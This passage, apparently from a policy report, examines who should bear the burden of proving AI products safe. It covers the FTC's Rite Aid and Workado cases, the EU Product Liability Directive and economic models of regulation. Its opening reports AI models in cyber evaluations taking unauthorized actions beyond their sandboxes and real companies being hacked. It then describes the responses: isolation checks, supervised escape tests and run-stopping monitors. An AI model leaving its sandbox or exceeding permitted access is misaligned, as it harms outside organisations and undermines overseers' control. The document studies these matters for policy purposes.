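Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It restarted the internal ones after a brief pause, and on 31 August it announced that the external ones had resumed after several weeks, Reuters reported. The company also paused some higher-risk training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model, and the organisation should verify this before every evaluation. The organisation should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally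 inside a second sandbox. It should confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its target often looks for it elsewhere. A monitor should stop any run that goes out of bounds.

Prompts should now tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet. This small change is useful because the instruction still applies even if the configuration is wrong.

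These practices would probably have caught the open connection. However, Anthropic asks partners to commit to the practices and does not say that partners must send it the results of each check. Without those results, Anthropic would have only another assurance from a supplier, although a more specific one. An outside audit or an embedded evaluator could check whether partners keep their commitments. Anthropic also plans an independent review of the incidents by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

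Irregular has promised clearer documentation of each test's set-up, repeated name checks, more manual review and a team to challenge its assumptions. It also plans a white paper on good practice. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the company had worked with its partner to change the testing process, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on isolation, monitoring and incident reporting. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the UK institute also changed its procedures.

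General guidance on evaluating AI still does not cover how to configure sandboxes. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government institutes, leaves this to other documents, such as one from NIST.

No regulator appears to have assigned responsibility for the breaches by early November. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, confirmed in October that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute about recent tests and uses of AI agents. It announced no findings against them, but said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". In Washington, Casar called Anthropic's answers insufficient and set a deadline of 15 September for fuller ones, but a letter from one member of Congress cannot determine who was at fault. The Record asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any of the organisations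 harmed were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch, and none of them answered.

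## Evidence after harm in consumer protection and product liability

Companies can sell or use many AI products without first showing that the products are safe, but they may have to explain themselves later if somebody is harmed or an advertised claim turns out to be false. A company that expects this has a reason to test its products and keep the results. How strong that reason is depends largely on what happens to a company that has no results to show. Two American cases and a new EU law differ on this.

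### Rite Aid's face recognition

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of shoplifting and other offences. Software from two outside vendors compared customers' faces with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. When it found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones, usually with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company.

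According to the FTC's complaint (2023), the first vendor's contract made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the face recognition and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. The second vendor's alerts described each match as only "probable".

These disclaimers should have prompted Rite Aid to do its own checks. The FTC alleged that it asked neither vendor for test results and did not measure false matches during its pilot or regularly afterwards. Employees were supposed to record the outcome of every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they failed to do so for about two-thirds of alerts. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the system listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

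Even honest test results from a vendor would not have been enough for Rite Aid to predict how many false alerts it would get. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A shop with 1,000 visitors a day and a watchlist of 20,000 people would make 20 million comparisons and get about 20 false alerts every day. The number also depends on the photos, and many of Rite Aid's were blurry or badly lit. Rite Aid chose the photos and the length of the list, so it was in the best position to run the test.

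The records that did exist pointed to serious errors. Over five days, one watchlist entry produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops across the country. Another, which employees had added in the Bronx, produced more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of those alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match".

The FTC alleged that false matches led employees to follow customers, search them, publicly accuse them of theft and call the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her to a photo they had described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC said false matches were especially likely for women and for Black, Latino and Asian customers.

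The total number of false matches is unknown because Rite Aid did not count them. The FTC alleged that, without this count, the company had no reasonable basis for believing that any particular alert was accurate. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether relying on an untested system was unlawful in itself.

### What Rite Aid must show in future

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security or surveillance in its shops or on its websites. The settlement, which a judge signed on 23 February 2024, also required the company to delete the photos and videos it had used and any models or algorithms derived from them.

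The order is less strict about other biometric systems, such as voice or gait recognition. The HIPAA Journal reports that Rite Aid may not use them for security or surveillance without a comprehensive programme, which Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* describes as a monitoring programme to address certain risks. Under the order, both false matches and missed matches count as inaccurate results. If Rite Aid cannot control the risks, it must stop using the system, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The order has therefore changed the default, for Rite Aid alone, from using these systems to not using them.

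The order may not produce good records. A 2010 FTC order on data security had already required Rite Aid to choose vendors capable of protecting personal information and to keep relevant documents. But the FTC alleged that Rite Aid carried out many vendor assessments orally and had no documents to support them, even for vendors it considered high-risk.

### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The National Law Review's *Workado Settles FTC Over Alleged Misrepresentations AI Accuracy* quotes the FTC's finding that the tool was only 53% accurate in independent tests on general-purpose content, little better than chance.

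The training data probably explains much of the difference. Workado claimed that the developers had trained the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing. A high score on student essays would therefore have been poor evidence for a claim about blog posts.

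A test on just 20 blog posts could have exposed the problem. A tool with 98% accuracy would make four or more mistakes in less than 0.1% of such tests, while one with 53% accuracy would do so in more than 99% of them.

The FTC alleged that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado had not substantiated it when it made the claim (Federal Register, 2025). On the second ground, a seller could break the law even if its figure later proved correct. The order therefore requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" when it first makes a claim about the tool's effectiveness and, CyberScoop reports, each time it repeats the claim.

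Where experts in the field would expect it, this evidence has to be scientific. The proposed order, published by the FTC (2025), defines scientific evidence as tests, analyses, research or studies that meet two conditions:

- Qualified people conducted and evaluated them objectively.
- The profession generally accepts that such work gives accurate and reliable results.

Workado must also keep the underlying data. The definition sets no sample size or error rate, and it leaves much to the profession's judgement in a field with few settled methods. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that standards for AI claims are still developing but will probably require information about both testing and training. A company that downloaded a model without training records could still test the finished product, but it would have more trouble predicting which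 kinds of text the model would get wrong.

The rule doesn't cover a company that makes no claims, because it has nothing to substantiate. Rite Aid's first vendor protected itself in roughly this way, and the FTC sued Rite Aid, which had relied on the product, instead. But American courts sometimes hold vendors responsible. IAPP describes a 2019 case in which a court held that a seller of tenant-screening software had to obey the same housing discrimination rules as its landlord customers, although the seller argued that the landlords controlled the screening criteria.

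### Whether the two orders still stand

Neither order appears to have changed. The FTC's case pages listed no modification to Rite Aid's order as of November 2025 or to Workado's as of January 2026.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel those that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, the first such cancellation according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The FTC's head of consumer protection objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

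Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) concludes that the FTC will now want evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. Unfairness was the legal basis of the Rite Aid case, and that order seems fairly safe under this test, given the searches and accusations. But if the FTC waits for harm, a retailer that has just installed an untested system has less to fear from the agency until harm occurs.

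### Who can be liable under the EU's new directive

The FTC chooses whom to sue, whereas the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets injured people sue for compensation themselves. They must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on someone else's computers.

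The new directive covers products placed on the market on or after 9 December 2026. Its original text said "after 9 December", which left products first sold on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one, so the EU corrected it in May 2026. If the small firm first sold the hospital's note-writing assistant before 9 December 2026, the old rules apply, although a later substantial update could make it a new product under the new directive.

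| Party | When it can be liable | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product is defective, including because of a component it built in | The small firm |
| Component maker | Its component made the product defective | The model's developer, if it supplied the model commercially |
| Importer | The manufacturer is outside the EU | A distributor that brought the assistant in |
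| Distributor | It cannot name a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of a request | A reseller |
| Modifier | It substantially changes the product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service | The hospital, if it retrained the assistant itself |

An injured patient can claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then try to recover a share from the others. A contract cannot limit what a company owes the injured person, so a disclaimer like the one Rite Aid accepted would not protect a vendor against the patient's claim. The liable companies' roles only partly match those in the AI Act.

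### Free models in commercial products

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a product it sells, the manufacturer, not the volunteer who wrote the software, is liable for its defects. The small firm would therefore be liable for defects in an anonymous hobbyist's model and could not claim against the hobbyist under the directive.

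A company that gives away a model to attract customers may still be liable as a component maker, because the directive treats supply as commercial even without payment if it is part of a business. The directive's preamble describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may run, study, change and pass on. A model licensed only for research would not fit this description, and it is unclear whether a model with public parameters and secret training data would.

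It is also uncertain whether datasets count as products. The preamble says that information is not a product, so someone injured by a model trained on a poisoned dataset might have no claim against whoever published the data.

According to the preamble, the exemption is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation. The exemption also puts the risk on the one party in the chain that decided to use the model in medicine, which seems fair. But a small firm may not be able to pay compensation for a serious injury.

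### A patient, a missing allergy and no records

Suppose the firm sells the assistant to an EU hospital in 2027. A patient tells her doctor that she is allergic to penicillin, but the final note does not mention the allergy. Another doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient spends a week in intensive care. The firm downloaded the model from an anonymous account, kept no test results and deletes each recording after the visit.

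The patient has to prove her injury, the defect and the causal link between them. Her medical records prove the injury. For the defect and the causal link, the directive provides five presumptions, each of which the firm may rebut.

| What she has to show | What the court then presumes | Her prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The firm failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect | Poor, if the firm really has none |
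| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | Depends on the rule |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury | A defect | Poor |
| The product is defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The causal link | Good, once she has established the defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, the causal link or both | Probably her best chance |

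The claimant can ask for disclosure once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible. But the firm has to disclose only relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". It may have to compile what it has into a new document, but it cannot include test results that don't exist. The preamble leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, and a court could hardly order whoever runs an anonymous account to produce evidence. So the presumption that applies when a firm hides a bad test report may not apply when the firm never ran the test.

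The presumption about safety rules could fill part of this gap, because the preamble says it covers products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. But the AI Act's duties for medical devices do not start until August 2028, so in 2027 the patient would have to find a breach of some other mandatory rule. A missing line in a fluent note is also not an obvious malfunction like the preamble's example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.

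The remaining way to get a presumption of defect is to argue that proof is excessively difficult. The patient does not have to explain how the model works or why that makes her case hard, but she must show that a defect is likely. The model's unknown origin probably isn't enough, because being unable to rule out a backdoor does not make one likely. Her expert would do better to run the assistant on 500 recordings of other patients who mention an allergy. If it omits 10 of the allergies, or 2%, she can argue that people are entitled to expect better. The firm might reply that doctors who type their own notes omit allergies just as often.

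Suppose the court accepts that the 2% rate is a defect. She still has to connect it to her own note. If doctors catch 90% of the omissions, 0.2% of allergies still go missing because of the assistant. If another 0.3% are missing because the patient never mentioned them, the chance that the assistant was responsible for a given missing allergy is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%.

Without her own word, this evidence falls short of the "more probable than not" standard that many courts would require. But a penicillin reaction is a typical result of a missing allergy warning, so the court would presume the causal link. The firm would then have to show that something else was responsible, for example that she never mentioned the allergy. It cannot do so because it deleted the recording, even though having no records helped it avoid another presumption.

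### How she could still lose

The patient loses if she cannot establish that the assistant was defective or probably defective. She could also lose if the hospital's system shows that the draft contained the allergy and the doctor deleted it. If the doctor merely failed to notice the omission, the firm remains fully liable to the patient, because a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A warning to check every draft does not make a defective product safe either.

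The firm has another defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. This might excuse an undetectable backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described, but it would not excuse ordinary omissions that a trial with a few hundred recordings would reveal. Proving that a defect was undiscoverable is difficult without records, and the patient could reply that the real defect was the lack of safeguards around an uninspected model. EU countries may keep existing exceptions to this defence, or introduce new ones for specific types of product.

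She may have trouble even if the directive favors her, because national governments must first write it into law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June 2026 and that other countries' drafts differed noticeably. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses don't count by themselves, so most of the shoppers whom Rite Aid's employees stopped would have had no claim under it, and neither would people who paid for Workado's detector.

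### The AI Liability Directive

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped some of these people. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to fill gaps in ordinary liability law, such as how it handles harm from systems that learn and behave unpredictably, but formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) links the withdrawal to worries about over-regulation after the United States turned towards deregulation. This is a lawyer's interpretation, not the Commission's official explanation.

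National law therefore still mostly governs claims outside the product directive, including many against a hospital or shop that uses an AI product without making or altering it. A patient who sues the hospital for careless use of the assistant would not get the presumptions that help her in a claim against the firm.

Britain is considering moving closer to the EU's product rules. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products under the UK's strict liability law. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

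### Is liability too late for severe harm?

One objection to relying on liability is that compensation cannot undo a death. It may not cover the financial cost either, since a company can pay only what it has. If a firm has assets of €2 million and a fault in its assistant causes €50 million of harm, patients bear at least 96% of the loss unless someone else pays. EU countries may set up compensation schemes for such cases but do not have to. Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy two months before the FTC sued it, and the settlement set aside none of its assets for the customers its employees had stopped.

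Insurance could close some of this gap, but Bauer notes in *Three Ceilings* (2026) that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. He also argues that a promise to pay is worth less when failures are hard to prove. His model concerns professional services between businesses, and he runs a compliance firm. But the patient would face much the same problem of proof, especially if her expert checked the 500 notes with a language model similar to the assistant's.

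Liability affects what companies do long before anyone sues. Matheson, for example, advises makers of medical products to keep evidence about safety and past decisions where they can find it quickly. It also recommends contracts with developers that give the manufacturer the information it needs to investigate a safety problem. A manufacturer that followed this advice would have trouble using a model from an anonymous account.

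This reply is convincing for a company with money to lose and customers who will notice failures. It is weaker for a small firm that expects any serious accident to bankrupt it, since a larger damages award would cost its owners nothing more. It also depends on companies anticipating a court case, and Rite Aid kept poor records even under an FTC order. A check before use therefore seems necessary where many people could die at once, whatever the liability rules are.

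Before it buys the assistant, the hospital can get some of the benefit early by asking the firm for the file it would give a court if a patient sued. If the firm has no such file, the hospital finds out while it can still decide not to buy.

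## Arguments and economic models on where the burden should lie

If the small firm has no safety file to show, the hospital can buy from someone else. Lawmakers have a harder decision because they must say who should have produced the file. The usual candidates are the developer, the deployer, the state, and whoever claims that the product is dangerous. There is a good argument for each, but any of them may be unable to produce the evidence.

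### The developer, who knows the training

While training a model, a developer can easily record what data it used and who had access. Outsiders can rarely reconstruct this afterwards. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) lists several proposals that build on this advantage. Buhl and colleagues would have developers write safety cases, and Hadfield and Clark would have them buy compliance services in a regulated market. The reasoning behind these proposals is that developers know more about their models than regulators do, so developers should bear the risk of failing to demonstrate compliance.

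In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026) takes a much stronger position. He would like an international agreement banning superintelligent AI until somebody can prove it safe.

The main objection is that a developer can't prove everything that matters. It can't show that a large language model has no hidden trigger, and it doesn't know that a hospital will use the model for clinical notes. Requiring it to prove safety in general would amount to a ban. A ban may be acceptable for a technology that Dickens fears could kill everyone, but it is hard to justify for ordinary products. Supporters can reply that the developer should have to prove only where its data came from, what its tests found and which uses those tests covered.

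The cost of compliance is another worry. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 admission that new rules are easier for a company the size of Facebook to follow than for a small one. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but buyers would then know least about those developers' models.

### The deployer, who chose the input

The hospital knows its patients and decides whether to use the assistant. If it has to justify that decision, it has a reason to prefer suppliers with good records, which gives suppliers a reason to keep them. Reed and colleagues would regulate the whole supply chain but keep the regulated organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible. They observe that users best understand how they will use a system, and so what could happen if it fails.

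They also supply the main objection, which is that a party carrying the whole burden must answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. The hospital controls whether it uses the model but cannot know how the training went. (Microsoft, which sells AI to many regulated organisations, funded the research, though the authors take responsibility for its views.)

A defender of this position can reply that the hospital is responsible only for its choice, and that it did not have to pick a model with no history. This reply is convincing as long as a better-documented product exists or the hospital can manage without one, but less so if every supplier keeps its training data secret.

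### The state, which isn't selling the product

A company that tests its own product chooses the tests and profits from a good result. For example, the benchmarks DeepSeek chose made its V4 Pro model look better than it was.

Even honest companies can misjudge risk. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) analyse a market in which developers hold different beliefs about risk and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. They find that taxing the harm AI causes does not lead to the best outcome for society in this market. Instead, the regulator should decide whether to release a system immediately or try it in a sandbox first, and then use what it learns to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

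The main objection is that governments have interests too, and may use their power unpredictably. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The department lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. A company in that position can hardly know what evidence would satisfy the government. Ramzanali and Lenhart propose that Congress create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency. An agency with published rules would be more predictable, but it would need enough staff to keep up with new models, and it could not test the assistant in every hospital.

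The state can oversee safety testing without running the tests itself. According to the Washington Examiner, some Trump administration officials wanted the White House to regulate AI "like an FDA drug". Drug companies generally pay for the trials of their own drugs, and the FDA decides whether the results are good enough. The company therefore still has the burdens of production and persuasion, but it has to persuade a regulator that does not profit from approval.

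### The accuser, because nobody can prove a negative

Nobody could publish an open-weight model if publishers had to prove that their models contained no backdoors. This is the best argument for requiring whoever claims a model is dangerous to prove it, and the argument is stronger if open models are valuable.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that open-weight models are valuable, although his own remedy is to build safeguards into computing hardware. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, a small downloaded model may be the only practical way to run AI locally. He also argues that restrictions can lead people to hide their use of AI. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.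 If a hospital refuses every note-writing assistant, its doctors may paste transcripts into a public chatbot instead.

However, people who challenge an input often cannot get the evidence they need. American researchers could not lawfully look at the images they suspected in LAION-5B, and the students whom Britain accused of cheating could not inspect the workings of the voice test they had to challenge. Harm may also occur before anyone can prove the danger. Gomes acknowledges that users can strip a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. He replies that the same attack worked on a closed model whose owner let customers fine-tune it, so restricting downloads would not remove the danger.

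A more general reply is to separate the burden of persuasion from the burden of producing evidence. The accuser would still have to persuade the decision-maker, but the publisher would have to hand over its records if there were a specific and plausible sign of danger. This would help against a known publisher but not an anonymous account.

### When a rule for one company changes what another does

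*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how a rule for a developer or a deployer could change the other company's behaviour. Arguments about developers and deployers often assume that it would not. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in July 2026, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*.

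Laufer explains the idea with a restaurant analogy in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East). If restaurants had to inspect every ingredient and suppliers had no duties, suppliers might relax their own checks. One of his examples is a company that adapts a general-purpose model to summarise clinical notes, much as the small firm does.

The game has a regulator, a developer and a downstream firm that adapts the developer's model. They move in this order:

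1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one company or both.
2. The companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer brings the technology to a safety level *g*, or drops out.
4. The downstream firm raises it to a final level *s*, or drops out.
5. The companies share the revenue. If either has dropped out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the companies invest in. Revenue is proportional to final safety, and each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds. If all these constants equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, their payoffs are

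developer: ½*s* − *g*²

downstream firm: ½*s* − (*s* − *g*)².

The downstream firm moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. Without regulation, the firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens at 0.25. The developer knows this and makes the same calculation, so it also invests 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

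Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the downstream firm alone. The product was already safer than that, but the rule lets the developer invest nothing and rely on the firm to reach the floor. The firm receives 0.245 in revenue and spends 0.49² = 0.2401, so it earns 0.0049, which is barely better than dropping out. The developer earns 0.245 for doing nothing. Without the rule, this strategy would not have worked, because the firm would have added only 0.25 and the developer would have received only 0.125.

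If the minimum safety level is 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the final product, each company adds 0.5. Each receives 0.5 and spends 0.25, leaving a profit of 0.25. Both do better than they would without regulation, and the product is twice as safe.

| Rule | Developer invests | Final safety | Developer earns | Downstream firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
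| Floor of 0.49 for the downstream firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 1 for the downstream firm | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 and 1 for the two companies | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The companies could not have reached the last result by promising each other to invest more. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the firm would earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, and the developer would be left with 0.125. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" because it stops the firm from breaking such a promise. They suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

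The claim that weak regulation is worse than none is broader than the result. In this example, a floor below 0.375 for the downstream firm changes nothing, one between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and one above 0.5 makes it safer. Safety falls most, by about a quarter, when the floor is just above 0.375. As the third row shows, a strict floor for the downstream firm alone can also bring safety to 1, but it leaves the firm with no profit. Regulating the developer too spreads the work more evenly, which lowers the total cost.

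Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some weak safety floor lowers safety. The developer does not always withdraw completely, however. In the paper's example with a floor of 0.49, if the companies choose the split that maximises their combined payoff, the developer takes about 88% of the revenue and still invests 0.245. Safety still falls to 0.49, and the downstream firm earns nothing. In simulations where the companies could also invest in performance, a floor again lowered safety when it was just below the unregulated level and applied mostly to the downstream firm.

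This is all theory, based on no observations of real companies, and Laufer says the paper does not measure the effect of any existing law. The game assumes that each company can predict the other's response, that customers pay more for a safer product, and that the regulator can measure safety and punish every violation. It also treats safety as a single quantity, so the downstream firm can make up for anything the developer leaves out. The small firm can add checks to make up for some faults, but it cannot make up for missing training records.

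The result doesn't fit an anonymous hobbyist's model either. A hobbyist who gives a model away gets no share of the revenue and, in this game, invests nothing in safety with or without a rule. The downstream firm then provides all the safety. It reaches 0.5 without regulation, so a floor of 0.49 has no effect.

The warning is more relevant to commercial suppliers. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* gives third-party safety audits as an example of what a developer might cut, so a rule for downstream firms could reduce the available evidence as well as the product's safety. According to the article, American states have mostly focused on downstream uses, while federal policymakers have paid more attention to developers. The EU's AI Act places duties on both developers and downstream firms. Comparing what developers do under these arrangements would test the theory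 better than more simulations.

### Which mistakes each presumption limits

Even if everybody invests in safety, a regulator will sometimes approve a bad product or refuse a good one. Its starting presumption, which decided the outcome of the hospital's trial of 200 notes, also determines which mistake it can limit. The regulator can limit wrongful approvals by presuming that a product is unsafe, or wrongful refusals by presuming that it is safe.

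Suppose 1,000 note-writing assistants apply for approval. Of these, 900 put invented statements in 1% of their notes and 100 do so in 4%. The regulator checks 200 notes from each assistant and accepts at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting its presumption.

| Presumption | Decision rule | Bad assistants approved | Good assistants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Approve if 3 or fewer notes contain invented statements | 4 of 100 | 128 of 900 |
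| Safe | Refuse if 6 or more notes contain invented statements | 19 of 100 | 14 of 900 |

Presuming that the assistants are unsafe prevents about 15 wrongful approvals but causes about 113 more wrongful refusals. The presumption is worthwhile if a wrongful approval is at least eight times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. That ratio is plausible for clinical notes, since doctors can still type them if the regulator refuses an assistant.

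The presumption matters less when there is more evidence. With 400 notes from each assistant, the regulator could approve any assistant with 8 or fewer bad notes and make either mistake only about 2% of the time.

More notes would not help with a hidden trigger that the test never sets off. Any test that approves at most 5% of compromised assistants would also approve at most 5% of equally accurate clean ones. The regulator must then either refuse nearly all of them or accept that the test offers no protection against triggers.

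### When suppliers screen themselves

Singh and colleagues ask whether a regulator could design a test so that bad suppliers don't apply. In their scheme, a supplier pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence. The better its test results, the more it can earn under the licence, up to a cap. The supplier carries the burden of proof because the regulator presumes that the product does not comply.

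In one experiment, the fee is 15 and the cap is 250. The regulator can set the test so that a bad supplier has at most a 15/250 = 6% chance of earning the full 250. Its expected revenue is then at most 15, which only covers the fee, so it has no reason to enter. A good supplier with a better chance can expect a profit. The test must become stricter as the market becomes more valuable. If the cap were 2,500 and the fee stayed at 15, the regulator could allow a bad supplier only a 0.6% chance.

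The main theorem says when such a scheme can keep out every bad supplier and still attract every good one. This is possible only if any random mixture of products that fail the requirement also fails it. (There is also a technical condition about products exactly on the boundary.)

Many sensible requirements do not meet this condition. Suppose a requirement allows an assistant to put invented statements in at most 2% of notes for patients with local accents, and at most 2% of notes for everyone else. One model has rates of 0.5% and 3%, and another has 3% and 0.5%, so both fail. But a supplier that sends each consultation to one of the two models at random has a rate of 1.75% for both groups and passes, without improving either model.

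Singh and colleagues consider this a way around the regulation. That seems too harsh in this example, because each group of patients gets an error rate below the limit. It would be evasion if the regulator wanted every model to be sound, perhaps because the supplier might later use just one of them. But a regulator that refuses the mixture must also refuse a legitimate single model with a 1.75% error rate for both groups, since their test results look the same.

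Checklists generally have this problem, because two products can fail different items but pass them all when mixed. Singh and colleagues suggest either refusing every possible mixture, which excludes some good products, or replacing the checklist with a weighted average. An average prevents this but may hide poor results for one group. The first model above would pass a 2% limit on the average of its two rates, even though it fails patients with other accents.

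They tried the scheme on models that distinguish land birds from water birds in photographs. One model often relied on the background, such as water, instead of the bird. Its supplier never recovered the fee, while the supplier of a better model reached the cap.

The theorem helps regulators write rules that suppliers cannot easily game, but it is little help with models of unknown origin. The scheme works because suppliers know how good their products are and stay away if they expect to lose money. The small firm does not know whether its model has a backdoor, so it cannot use that information to decide whether to stay away. A saboteur who wants to get a compromised model into hospitals may be willing to lose the fee.

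### Should whoever holds the records have to persuade?

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, argue from copyright law that the party that controls the provenance records should bear the burden of persuasion. They are concerned with models trained on the output of other models. Suppose a developer trains a model on pirated novels, and another company trains a second model on text generated by the first. A novelist who sues the second company normally has to show that it had access to her book and that its output is substantially similar. After several generations of models, she may be unable to show either.

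Mukherjee and Chang adapt the "fruit of the poisonous tree", a doctrine that can exclude evidence derived from an unlawful search. Under their proposal, if a court found that training a model infringed copyright, it would presume that models derived mainly from that model were tainted too. Developers of the derived models could rebut the presumption by proving that their models had an independent and lawful origin or had been rebuilt to remove the problem. Otherwise, rights holders could take action against commercial use of the models. The proposal puts the burden on these developers because they can easily get the decisive evidence, while a rights holder such as a novelist cannot.

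The main objection comes from the legal scholar Mark Lemley, who warned in 2017 that a strict version of the doctrine in intellectual property could penalise valuable products that do not infringe. Mukherjee and Chang reply that their presumption is rebuttable, applies only after a court's finding and would lead to proportionate remedies.

Part of this applies to safety. If investigators confirm that a widely used model has a backdoor, it would be reasonable to presume that models fine-tuned from it are affected until their developers show otherwise, because the developers know how they changed the model and the hospitals using it do not. Models trained on its output might also deserve suspicion, since a teacher model can pass on preferences through data that looks harmless. Developers should be able to rebut the presumption here too, because preferences do not always transfer and further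 training may weaken a backdoor.

The argument is weaker when nobody has found a fault. Mukherjee and Chang's presumption begins with a court's finding against a particular model, and an unknown origin is not such a finding. Proving provenance also settles less in safety than in copyright. A company can largely answer the novelist's claim by proving it never used her work, directly or through another model, but it may still have a dangerous model after proving where all its data came from, because a reputable website can contain poisoned documents.

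The parties also differ in whether they hold the relevant records. A company that trains a model on another model's output knows which model it used, so it can fairly be asked to prove which one. The small firm only downloaded a model, and any records of that model's training belong to someone the firm cannot identify. A rule that applied only to parties with records would miss the firm and give other companies a reason to keep none. A safety rule would therefore also have to cover companies that should have kept records and companies that chose a model without any.
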